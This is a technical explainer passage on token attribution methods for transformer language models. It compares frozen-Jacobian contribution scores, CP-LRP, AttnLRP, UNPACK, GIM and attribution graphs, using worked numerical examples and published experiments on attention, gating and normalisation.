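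Their paper doesn't discuss gated feed-forward blocks. Achtibat and colleagues extended the paper's method, CP-LRP, to these blocks by analogy so that they could compare it with AttnLRP on Llama 2. They held the nonlinear factor constant and passed the score through the other factor, as Golden does in SwiGLU. Apart from small numerical stabilisers, CP-LRP scores for a Llama model are therefore the same as the contribution scores of the frozen Jacobian, so evidence about one applies to the other.

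### AttnLRP splits the product equally

AttnLRP gives each of N multiplied factors 1/N of the score. Achtibat and colleagues derive this in two ways. One starts from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a linear function plus a constant. At a = 2 and b = 3, the approximation of ab is

3a + 2b − 6.

The three terms are 6, 6 and −6. Splitting the constant −6 equally between the two factors leaves each with 3. Dropping the constant and scaling the two 6s down until they add up to the output gives the same result.

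But dividing the constant equally is an assumption. If we subtracted all of it from a's term, the scores would be 0 and 6, as if we had frozen a. So the Taylor expansion can justify either rule, depending on how we divide the constant.

The other derivation uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could join. If an absent factor is set to zero, the first factor to join adds nothing and the second adds 6. Each factor joins second in half of the orders, so each receives 3.

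This is a better argument for equality, because it treats the factors alike and has no leftover constant. But it assumes that zero is a sensible value for absence. Zero is sensible for Swish, since Swish(0) = 0, but less natural for an attention weight, because softmax turns equal raw scores into equal nonzero weights.

Suppose a head attends to four tokens, and one token has a weight of 0.3 and a value entry of 2, so its term is 0.6. If an absent weight means the uniform weight of 0.25, the value entry alone would produce 0.5. The weight adds nothing if it is introduced before the value and 0.1 if it is introduced after, so its Shapley share is 0.05 and the value's is 0.55. This split is close to the one that freezing gives. With a weight of 0.9, the term is 1.8 and the shares are 0.65 and 1.15, which is closer to an equal split. The Shapley argument therefore supports AttnLRP's rule more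 strongly in feed-forward blocks than in attention heads that spread their attention widely.

### Implementing the split

To split a product equally, Arras and colleagues use the half-detached form

ŷ = ½ab + [½ab],

where the brackets mark a detached value. Only the first half has a gradient, and its derivative with respect to a is ½b. If f is the target, the score of a is

a · ½b · ∂f/∂y = ½ · y · ∂f/∂y,

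which is half the score of y. By symmetry, b receives the other half.

The same trick produces any other split. Replacing the product with t·a[b] + (1 − t)·[a]b gives a share t to a and 1 − t to b. AttnLRP uses t = ½, and freezing a corresponds to t = 0. In a SwiGLU block, the equal split gives the average of the two frozen matrices above, which also reproduces the block's output exactly.

Without the factor of one half, each of the two quantities multiplied in an attention head would receive the full score. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the total then doubles at every such multiplication, and they point out that some earlier versions of LRP for transformers have this error.

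### The split depends on the order of multiplication

When three factors are multiplied, an equal split has the weakness that each factor's share depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the equal split to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the final multiplication gives 12 to that pair and 12 to the 4, and the pair's share then splits into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3.

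| Calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row follows from AttnLRP's general 1/N rule. All three rows sum to 24, but they give different attributions for the same function. You et al. call this a violation of implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should receive the same explanation. Leave-one-out scores, which measure the change when one input is removed, are 24 for every factor regardless of order.

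To see whether this matters outside arithmetic, they built two small attention networks without softmax and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks used the same weights, but one computed (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), which are equal because matrix multiplication is associative. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary transformers can't reorder this product because they apply softmax before multiplying by V, so the experiment shows that the weakness exists but doesn't measure how large it is in a language model.

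In SwiGLU, however, the number of factors is a matter of interpretation. AttnLRP counts two, Swish(a) and b, and gives half the relevance to each. Counting a, sigmoid(a) and b separately would give b a third.

Freezing avoids the problem of grouping. If we hold Q and K constant, both small networks reduce to the same fixed matrix applied to V, so their scores are identical. The result still depends on which factors we freeze, but once we have chosen them, the order of multiplication does not matter.

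### What happens at the softmax

Since AttnLRP gives half of the score to the attention weights, it needs a rule for passing that half back through softmax to the queries and keys. Let q_i be the raw attention scores, p_i the weights and R the score that each quantity receives. The rule is

R(q_i) = q_i (R(p_i) − p_i Σ_k R(p_k)).

Arras and colleagues prove that this is gradient × input for the softmax. The query and key then each receive half of the share assigned to their product.

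A head that attends to two tokens with raw scores of 2 and 0 gives them weights of 0.881 and 0.119. If their values along the target direction are 4 and 1, the head outputs 3.64, of which the values and the weights each receive 1.82. Applying the rule to the weights' share assigns 0.31 to the first raw score and zero to the second. The remaining 1.51, or 41% of the head's output, is not attributed to any token.

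Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss. They argue that part of the score should go to the hidden constant in softmax, which gives each of N zero inputs a weight of 1/N. The example partly supports them. If both raw scores were zero, the head would still output 2.5, so most of its output doesn't depend on the match between query and keys.

The size of the absorbed part is harder to defend. Once a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes in the raw scores barely affect the weights. The rule then gives almost no credit to the query and key that selected that token, though the value still receives its half.

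The individual scores are also somewhat arbitrary. Adding 1 to both raw scores in the example leaves the weights unchanged but changes the raw scores' attributions from 0.31 and 0 to 0.47 and −0.16. The attributions still sum to 0.31. Since each raw score involves a different key, this can move credit from one token to another without changing what the head does.

You et al. make a related criticism. When the raw attention scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal and the local derivative contains little information, yet removing one token could change the result a lot. When they bypassed the softmax in BERT, as CP-LRP does, the attributions agreed better with leave-one-out scores.

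One could instead make the softmax rule conserve the total, for example by distributing the constant equally among the raw scores. Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B with a question about the 1922 Everest expedition. Although this rule in principle has the conservation that AttnLRP lacks, its token scores were useless. They reached about 10^15 in absolute value and looked like random noise, whereas AttnLRP and CP-LRP kept the scores between −4 and 4. The scores grow this large because the modified rule can assign a non-zero score to a raw score of almost zero, and the next step back divides by that raw score.

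### What an error of 10^−13 can test

A small reconstruction error is good evidence that the code implements some valid decomposition, but the error can be just as small when a programmer has detached the wrong branch. For example, someone who meant to freeze Swish(Wx) but froze Zx and the sigmoid instead would get different token scores and the same tiny error. Higher precision wouldn't expose the mistake, because both reconstructions are exact.

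The choice of rule can also change the explanation. In the Everest example, the model had to supply the next digits of the height the climbers reached. AttnLRP scored the correct answer in the text highest, while CP-LRP concentrated on the beginning-of-text marker and also highlighted words such as "Context" and "attracts". The model may rely on the marker, so AttnLRP's explanation isn't necessarily more accurate just because it is easier to read. Benchmarks that remove or change tokens compare the methods more directly, and their results don't all favour the same one.

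*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares two methods for scoring attention heads and feed-forward blocks, rather than tokens. One is relevance patching, which uses LRP-style rules, and the other averages ordinary gradients between two inputs. Their scores for the same examples had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods differ in more than how they divide products, so the low correlation doesn't show how much that choice matters.

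### The case for freezing

The frozen Jacobian has advantages over other attribution methods. It needs no special rule for softmax, no value to represent an absent factor, and no decision about where to assign a leftover constant. It is also linear from the embeddings to the output, so if one divides an embedding into parts, such as a word vector and a position vector, the scores of the parts add up to the score of the whole.

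Its scores also have a definite meaning, because each one is the amount by which the target falls in a frozen run without that token's embedding. The score of "Marin" measures the content "Marin" sends along routes the full prompt has already set. For one product, an equal split is the average of two runs, each with a different factor held fixed, and it doesn't describe any single run of this kind.

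On this reading, the zero for "bridge" in the hidden unit is correct, because "bridge" sent no content through the gate. It is wrong only if we take it to mean that "bridge" didn't matter.

The reading fits attention better than it fits SwiGLU. A head's attention weight is a single number that scales an entire value vector, so it makes sense to treat the weight as part of the route and the vector as the content. In SwiGLU, both factors are vectors of the same size, computed from the same input, and only the Swish function distinguishes them. Golden's choice is reasonable there but has less support.

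We can check how much that choice matters for a given prompt with only three backward passes. We keep attention and normalisation frozen throughout and compute the token scores with t set to 0, ½ and 1 in the feed-forward blocks. If "Marin" ranks above "bridge" every time, their order doesn't depend on which of these three rules we use. If the order changes, exact reconstruction is no reason to prefer one ranking to another.

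## What influence disappears when attention and normalisation are held fixed?

With the attention weights frozen, a token can affect a head's output only through its value, not through its query or key. A head small enough to calculate by hand shows how much influence freezing them can hide.

### One attention head by hand

Suppose a head at the final position attends to two tokens, A and B, and every query, key and value is a single number. A has a key of ln 3 (about 1.10) and a value of 2. B has a key of 0 and a value of −2. The final token has a query of q = 1 and doesn't attend to itself.

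The raw attention scores are the query times each key, ln 3 and 0. Exponentiating them gives 3 and 1, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the output is

¾ × 2 + ¼ × (−2) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

The two terms are the frozen contributions of A and B. The query token contributes 0 because it supplies no value, but it still controls the sign of the output through the attention weights. Setting q to 0 makes the weights equal and the output 0, and setting q to −1 swaps the weights and makes the output −1.

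Comparing two prompts doesn't recover this influence. At q = −1, the frozen contributions are 0.5 for A and −1.5 for B. Subtracting these from the original scores gives a difference of 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for the query token, although only the query token changed.

The ordinary gradient accounts for changes in the attention weights. If p is A's weight, the output is 4p − 2. Since p rises with A's raw score at a rate of p(1 − p) = 3/16, the output rises at a rate of 3/4. Multiplying this by ln 3 gives A's key a score of 0.824, in addition to the 1.5 from its value. The query gets another 0.824 for the same match. This double counting appears as a factor of 2 in Ali and colleagues' conservation formula.

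| Measure | A | B | Query token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen contribution | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 2.324 | −0.5 | 0.824 |
| Fall in output after zeroing the embedding | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Fall in output after masking the token | 3 | −1 | – |

The gradient × input scores add up to 2.648, far more than the output of 1. Zeroing A's embedding sets both its key and its value to 0, so the head attends equally to A and B, and the output falls by 2, to −1. Masking A removes it from the softmax, so B gets all the attention and the output falls by 3, to −2. A's frozen score of 1.5 is how much the output would fall if A kept its attention weight but lost its value. B's frozen score matches the effect of zeroing B's embedding only because B's key was already 0.

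The ordinary gradient doesn't reliably recover this influence either. At q = 5, A's weight is 0.996 and the output is 1.98. Setting q to 0 would still reduce the output to 0, but gradient × input attributes only 0.09 to the query because the weights are already close to 0 and 1.

### A repeated name that decides the answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of these sentences, and the average difference is 3.56.

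By intervening on individual heads, they traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this record. (S stands for the subject, "John".)
3. The record enters the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
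4. The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The second "John" affects the output because it matches the first, and the match acts through a query and a key in step 1 and through queries in step 3. Freezing the pass holds the resulting attention weights fixed, so "Mary" gets credit for the content copied in step 4, but the second "John" gets credit only for content that reaches the output through values. The repetition's effect appears as a larger matrix for "Mary" and a smaller one for the first "John".

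Even the record copied in step 2 contains little about the second "John" itself. Wang and colleagues altered the position information written by the duplicate-token heads and some related heads. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of that effect. The position information comes from the first "John", so any attribution for it in a frozen pass would go to the first "John".

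In another of their tests, adding a sentence that mentions "Mary" again lowered the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases. If only content mattered, the model should have preferred "Mary" more strongly, because the name movers had a second "Mary" to copy. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the difference was 3.64. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the repeated "Mary", although Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens in these sentences.

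### Following credit through queries and keys

A backward pass can give credit to queries and keys if it has a rule for dividing that credit. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, propose such a method, called UNPACK. It starts with each component's contribution to the target and works backward to the embeddings. At an attention head, it divides the credit among the source positions and then splits each position's share into three equal branches:

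- The V branch goes to earlier components at the source position, in proportion to the content they supply through the value.
- The K branch goes to earlier components at the source position, in proportion to what they add to the raw attention score through the key.
- The Q branch goes to earlier components at the query position, in proportion to what they add to the raw score through the query.

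The frozen Jacobian has only the V branch. Applied to A's term of 1.5 in the head above, the three branches would give 1.0 to A and 0.5 to the query token. (UNPACK also limits how much nearly cancelling shares can grow, so its credits don't add up exactly.)

UNPACK's split into equal thirds is a convention, like AttnLRP's split into halves. If all of a head's sources have the same value vector, the query doesn't affect the head's output, but UNPACK still gives the Q branch a third of the credit. Freezing attention always gives that branch no credit.

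To test the method on the second "John", Chen and colleagues used the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" as the target. As a control, they used sentences with three different names. The table gives credit as a percentage of all positive credit, averaged over 100 sentences. The first two columns of figures show the credit for the third name in the control sentences, first when the target is that name and then when it is another name.

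| Model | Third name, for itself | Third name, for another name | Second "John", for "John" | First "John", for "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 23.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 22.2 |
| Pythia 160M | 30.9 | 14.1 | 1.5 | 26.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 19.9 | 1.9 | −18.1 | 48.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 15.5 | 4.4 | −39.6 | 41.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 35.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 14.7 | 4.1 | −29.3 | 33.9 |

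A name normally gets substantial credit for predicting itself, because models often copy names from the text. In GPT-2 small, the first "John" keeps this credit, but the second gets only about as much credit for "John" as an unrelated name would. This only partly fits the circuit, because the repetition makes the model less likely to predict "John", so a full account of its influence should give a negative score. UNPACK finds a negative score in only three of the six models.

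Chen and colleagues suggest that Pythia 2.8B has a less structured circuit. But it gives the correct name the highest average probability (47%) of the five Pythia models, so the method may be why it looks like an exception.

When they used only the K branch, the gap between the two mentions in GPT-2 small fell from 14.9 points to 7.3. They infer that the Q and V branches carry suppression that the K branch misses. But most of the difference comes from the first "John", whose credit rises from 15.5 to 22.2 when the other branches are included. The second "John" falls only from 8.2 to 7.3. They didn't test the V branch alone, so their results don't measure what freezing would lose.

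Starting the backward pass at a head instead of a logit gives better evidence for the branches. In GPT-2 small, the Q branch of the name movers led to S-inhibition heads in every run, usually as the strongest source. The V branch of the S-inhibition heads led to duplicate-token heads in 95% of runs. The K branch of the induction heads, which help detect the repetition, led to the expected heads in 98% of runs. Wang and colleagues had already described all three connections, and only the one through the V branch remains after freezing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one still has to know which branch to examine.

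### What attribution graphs leave out

Anthropic's attribution graphs freeze attention for the same reason as the frozen Jacobian, and their creators have described the cost in detail. The nodes of a graph are the tokens, the output logits and the active features, which are the interpretable parts of the trained substitute for the feed-forward blocks. The strength of the link from a source s to a feature t is

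A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is a derivative. To compute the derivative, Ameisen and colleagues stop the gradient at the feed-forward outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The links into a feature then add up to its input before the activation threshold. The link from a token is thus a frozen contribution to an intermediate feature.

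They write that for many prompts, this makes the graphs "essentially useless". For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows strong links from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model read from that token. In simpler models, induction heads attend to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt", which matches the current word. The graph doesn't show that both mentions of "Aunt" help select "Sally".

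The problem also affects ordinary words. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG", and the graph gives "National" almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word acts mainly by changing the attention patterns. If so, its low score is a poor measure of how much the word affects the completion.

### Splitting the attention score

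One can still trace the content under fixed attention weights first, and then explain the weights separately. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. In a text that mentions "WebM" twice, they first traced the prediction of the second "M" to features of the first "M". They then showed that a head attended to the first "M" because a feature for the current word "Web" matched a feature meaning that the previous word was "Web".

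Kamath and colleagues extended the approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the stream at the query position is a sum of features f_i with activations a_i, and the stream at the key position is a sum of features g_j with activations b_j, the raw attention score is

Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j),

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each position, so the calculation doesn't have to decide how much credit the query or the key deserves on its own.

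For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers reduced the features for such names in these heads' keys but left the values unchanged, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

To get this effect, they had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suggest that without freezing, later heads compensate by starting to attend to "Sally". Freezing can therefore also hide the model's ability to work around a change.

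In another case, the word that decides the answer acts largely through attention queries. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. The features behind both answers get strong input from "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group does so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Attribution from a frozen pass would include the content from "banana" in both cases but omit the colour word's influence through the queries.

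A position's raw score alone doesn't determine its attention weight, because softmax compares it with the scores of other positions. If B's key in the hand-worked head were also ln 3, A's raw score would stay the same, but its weight would fall from 3/4 to 1/2. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the features that reduce attention to a competing position.

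*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that accounts for this competition. It divides the stream at the query or key position into pieces, each written by one earlier component in one direction that the head reads. It then removes the most influential pieces one at a time, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the attention weight drops below a threshold. The removed pieces explain why the head attended to that token.

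ACC++ found that, on the indirect object task, GPT-2 small uses different signals depending on the order of the names. If the right answer is the second of the two names, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and a name mover uses that mark to find it. If the right answer comes first, the same name mover relies on more general cues. Ge and colleagues had also found different features for the two orders. For either order, a frozen pass would show a name mover copying the right name, but not how it found that name.

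ACC++ explains individual attention weights rather than dividing a logit among tokens, so it doesn't replace token scores. It also doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward block to write a given signal. Franco and colleagues rely on a language model to describe the signals. By their test, 63% of the descriptions for GPT-2 small were better than chance, but only 31% of those for Gemma 2 2B were.

All these methods are hard to apply in practice because there are so many attention weights to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number by training GPT-2 further so that each head attends to fewer tokens. After this training, it took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the strength of a link in the attribution graph. However, this shorter explanation describes the retrained model,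 not the original.

### How one token shrinks the contributions of others

A token can also influence the output by changing the size of the residual stream. Suppose the final stream has four channels. Token A contributes (4, 0, 0, 0), token B contributes (0, 3, 0, 0), and the target is the first channel after normalisation. The root mean square of (4, 3, 0, 0) is 2.5, so the target is 4/2.5 = 1.6. With the root mean square held fixed, A scores 1.6 and B scores 0. Without B, however, the root mean square would be 2 and the target would be 4/2 = 2, so B lowers the target by 0.4.

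Using the difference between two logits as the target doesn't solve this, because the difference shrinks along with the logits. If the target in the example is such a difference, B reduces the odds between the two words from 7.4:1 to about 5:1, which makes the model less confident without changing which word is more likely.

A frozen score can even have the wrong sign. Suppose A contributes (3.5, 0, 0, 0) and B contributes (0.5, 3, 0, 0). The stream is the same as before, and B's score is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Removing B leaves (3.5, 0, 0, 0), which has a root mean square of 1.75, so the target rises from 1.6 to 2 even though B's score is positive.

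In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) derive a formula for this effect when they replace the output of an attention head in the last layer. If the denominator changes from r to r′, then

change in logit = (r/r′ − 1) × old logit + (r/r′) × change in the head's contribution.

Freezing sets r′ equal to r, which leaves only the change in the head's contribution. In the example just given, where r/r′ is 1.43, the formula gives 0.43 × 1.6 − 1.43 × 0.2 = 0.4.

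Rushing and Nanda tested one attention head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most to the correct prediction. Setting the head's output to zero reduced the normalisation denominator every time, and replacing it with an output from unrelated text did so in 91% of cases. A smaller denominator enlarges everything that remains, which partly makes up for the loss of the head. They estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of the compensation they observed after removing heads.

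The resulting error in frozen scores can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) used a frozen denominator to calculate every attention head's direct contribution to the correct word's logit in GPT-2 small. It compared each contribution with the actual change in the logit when the head's output was subtracted just before the final normalisation. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the actual change. The final normalisation is the only nonlinear step on this route, so it accounts for the whole gap. This figure is for heads, though, and contributions from tokens pass through many more normalisation steps.

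Some neurons act mainly by changing the normalisation denominator. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward block of several models, including GPT-2 small and Llama 2 7B. These neurons write large vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. The vectors barely affect the logits directly, but they increase the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation shrinks all the other contributions.

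Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect depends on changes in the normalisation denominator. They set each neuron's activation to its average, first letting the denominator change and then holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the model's loss was about the same both times. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the denominator fixed, in some cases only a small fraction of its original size. Entropy neurons make the model less confident when a text repeats an earlier sequence. With attention and normalisation frozen, the repeated tokens would get almost no credit for this drop in confidence.

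*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) also finds features in these nearly ignored directions, and its ablations suggest that a model uses one such direction to adjust its confidence through RMSNorm.

A model can compensate for a change in ways that don't depend on normalisation. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ran this kind of experiment on GPT-2 small with the normalisation denominators frozen. Its method for finding the backup heads then worked slightly better, with the chance of ranking a backup head above a non-backup head rising from 94% to 98%. The backup heads' response therefore doesn't depend on rescaling.

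Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation itself from GPT-2 by replacing each denominator with a constant, one at a time, and training the model further after each step. The loss rose only slightly, and the 49% gap disappeared. But attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal value, did not improve significantly. Normalisation is therefore unlikely to be the main source of error in those estimates.

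## Can the scores predict what happens when a token is changed or removed?

Suppose "Marin" has a contribution score of 1.5 for the word "most". If we take "Marin" out of the prompt, the logit for "most" falls by 1.5 in the frozen model, because the attention weights, gates and denominators stay the same. The real model recomputes all of them, so the logit could fall by more or less than 1.5, or even rise.

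### Share, small shift and replacement

| Name | Question about token i | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Share | How much of the present output comes from its term? | w·J_i^+ x_i |
| Small-shift response | What does a tiny shift δ of its embedding do? | w·J_i δ |
| Replacement effect | What happens if another token takes its place? | w·(y(x′) − y(x)) |

Here x is the original prompt and x′ is the prompt with the new token. Strictly, the frozen Jacobian gives only the share. Computing the small-shift response requires the ordinary Jacobian, and computing the replacement effect requires running the model again on x′.

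An exact formula shows what the frozen scores leave out of the replacement effect. Each prompt has its own frozen sum, and subtracting one from the other gives

y(x′) − y(x) = J_i^+(x)(x′_i − x_i) + Σ_k (J_k^+(x′) − J_k^+(x)) x′_k.

The term with x′_i − x_i applies the original matrix to the change in the embedding, so we can compute it without running the model on x′. The sum over k contains the changes in the matrices of all the tokens, including the ones we didn't replace. We can compute this sum only by running the model on x′, and that run already gives us the replacement effect.

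The sum over k would be small if the matrices changed slowly, but Golden calls them "extremely different" a short distance away in embedding space. Golden sees little need to explore the space between vocabulary embeddings, which makes the response to small shifts less interesting. But that doesn't help predict the effect of replacing a token, because the nearest real alternative to a word is usually far away.

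If two embeddings have the same length and cosine similarity c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c) times that length. At c = 0.2, this is 1.26 times the length, so swapping one word for the other moves the embedding further than setting it to zero. Swapping moves it less only if c is above 0.5. Llama normalises each embedding before the first attention block, so the distance relative to the embedding's length matters more than the absolute distance.

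Deleting a token is a different intervention because it moves every later token one place to the left, which changes the rotary angles between the tokens before the deleted one and those after it. The formula above doesn't cover deletion because there is no x′_i at the deleted position.

### The hidden comparison with zero

We can also write a contribution score as w·J_i^+(x_i − 0), which shows that the score measures the token relative to an all-zero embedding. No ordinary word has that embedding, so it never appeared in training.

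The choice of zero as the baseline affects the score. With g_i = w·J_i^+ as before, the score against any other baseline b is g_i·(x_i − b). Suppose g_i is (1, 1), "Marin" has the embedding (3, 1) and "Oakland" has (3, 0). "Marin" scores 4 against zero but only 1 against "Oakland", because 3 of the 4 comes from the first channel, where the two embeddings are equal. Scores against a nonzero baseline add up to the logit minus the sum of the terms g_i·b, instead of the logit itself.

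Setting a token's embedding to zero in the real model leaves its position holding a mix of information from the earlier tokens, an effect that the token's contribution score doesn't include. In Llama's first layer, the zero vector produces a zero query, so every raw attention score is 0 and the position attends equally to itself and everything before it. It therefore picks up an average of the earlier tokens' values, and the next normalisation scales that average up to the usual size.

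Some models have a better baseline for attribution because they are trained on text with missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns to reconstruct text in which a mask token has replaced anywhere from none to all of the words. The model therefore learns to represent a position that carries no information, and attribution can compare a word with that representation instead of with an input that did not appear in its training. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

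However, a mask stands for an unknown word, not a missing one, so masking a word may have little effect if the surrounding text makes it easy to guess. A good baseline also doesn't correct a frozen score. Even if we used the mask's embedding as b, the gradient g_i would still come from the pass with the word present, using attention weights that the word helped to set.

### Two tokens with the same information

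Removing one token can have no effect when another token supplies the same information. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one attention head and three tokens, where the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen contribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient for its raw attention score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
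| Fall in output after suppressing its raw attention score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we suppress A's raw attention score, softmax moves its weight to B, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. Suppressing B alone doesn't change the output either. Suppressing both moves all the weight to C, and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues call the compensation between A and B "attention self-repair".

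The frozen contributions of A and B overstate the effect of removing either token alone, but their sum matches the effect of removing both. The match depends on C's value being zero. If C had a value of 0.4, removing A and B would lower the output by only 0.6, while their frozen contributions would still add up to 1.

The ordinary gradient doesn't reveal the redundancy. Let a_j be the raw attention score of position j, s_j its weight, z the target, and c_j the derivative of z with respect to s_j. Differentiating through softmax gives

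∂z/∂a_j = s_j (c_j(1 − s_j) − Σ_{k≠j} c_k s_k).

Suppose c_j equals c at every position with a substantial weight. The weights add up to 1, so the sum is about c(1 − s_j), which cancels the term before it and leaves a gradient of about zero. The formula also simplifies to s_j(c_j − Σ_k s_k c_k), so the gradient depends on how far a token's value along the target direction is from the head's average. If A's value equals that average, attending more to A can't change the output.

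To see whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues selected attention patterns in which several positions contributed substantially. In Llama 3.2 1B, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, suppressing the two largest raw scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. They measured the change at the head itself, so that later layers couldn't compensate for it. The result shows that redundancy is common in such patterns, but not how common it is across all heads.

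They argue that attribution should credit redundant tokens anyway. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, both soldiers are responsible, even though removing one bullet changes nothing. A backup component that starts to contribute only after another fails should get no credit for the original output. This argument supports treating the nonzero frozen scores of A and B as an account of what produced the output, but not as predictions of what removing a token would do. It is also hard to reconcile with conservation, because scores that add up to 1 can't give both tokens full responsibility.

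### Correcting the backward pass

GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, changes the backward pass in three ways and leaves the forward pass unchanged. It freezes the normalisation denominators. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies queries by keys, attention weights by values, or the two factors of a gated feed-forward block. It also recomputes each softmax at a higher temperature before differentiating.

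Raising the temperature makes the weights more even, so tokens with different values have more influence on the gradient. If the weights in the example were in the ratio 100:100:1 instead of 1:1:0, the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues use would change the ratio to 10:10:1. The gradient for A's raw score would then grow more than fourfold, because C would pull the head's average value further below A's value. Unlike the frozen Jacobian, GIM also lets credit pass through queries and keys.

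Edin and colleagues tested the scores on seven models and six datasets by replacing tokens with a space and measuring how the output changed. Comprehensiveness is the average relative fall in the output when the highest-scoring tokens are replaced first, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the same average when the lowest-scoring tokens are replaced first, so lower is better. On FEVER with Llama 3.1 8B, comprehensiveness was 0.46 for gradient × input, 0.65 for AttnLRP and 0.69 for GIM. GIM had the best results in most combinations of model and dataset, and AttnLRP did in several others.

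On FEVER, GIM also outperformed the method of Ali and colleagues, which freezes attention and normalisation, on both measures in all seven models. This is evidence against discarding the query and key paths, although the methods also differ in other ways.

Freezing normalisation alone gave mixed results. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding it to gradient × input improved sufficiency in Llama 3.2 1B from 0.71 to 0.36 (lower is better). In Qwen 2.5 3B, it made both measures worse, with comprehensiveness falling from 0.57 to 0.43 and sufficiency rising from 0.43 to 0.55. Combining frozen normalisation with the halving rule improved the results substantially in every model. The softmax change brought further improvement in most models but sometimes made the results worse in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that the gains came from correcting self-repair,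 because a higher temperature also alters the gradients in other ways.

### When an altered gradient predicts better than the true one

The true gradient gives the best linear estimate of the effect of a tiny change, but it may be inaccurate for a large one. The evidence on large changes comes mostly from internal components. Activation patching runs a model on one prompt, replaces one internal vector with the corresponding vector from another prompt, and measures the change in the output. It needs a separate run for every vector. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once by multiplying each difference between the two prompts' vectors by the ordinary gradient. Nanda, who introduced the technique, reports in *Attribution Patching* that it works decently for small pieces such as the output of one head and badly for large ones such as the residual stream.

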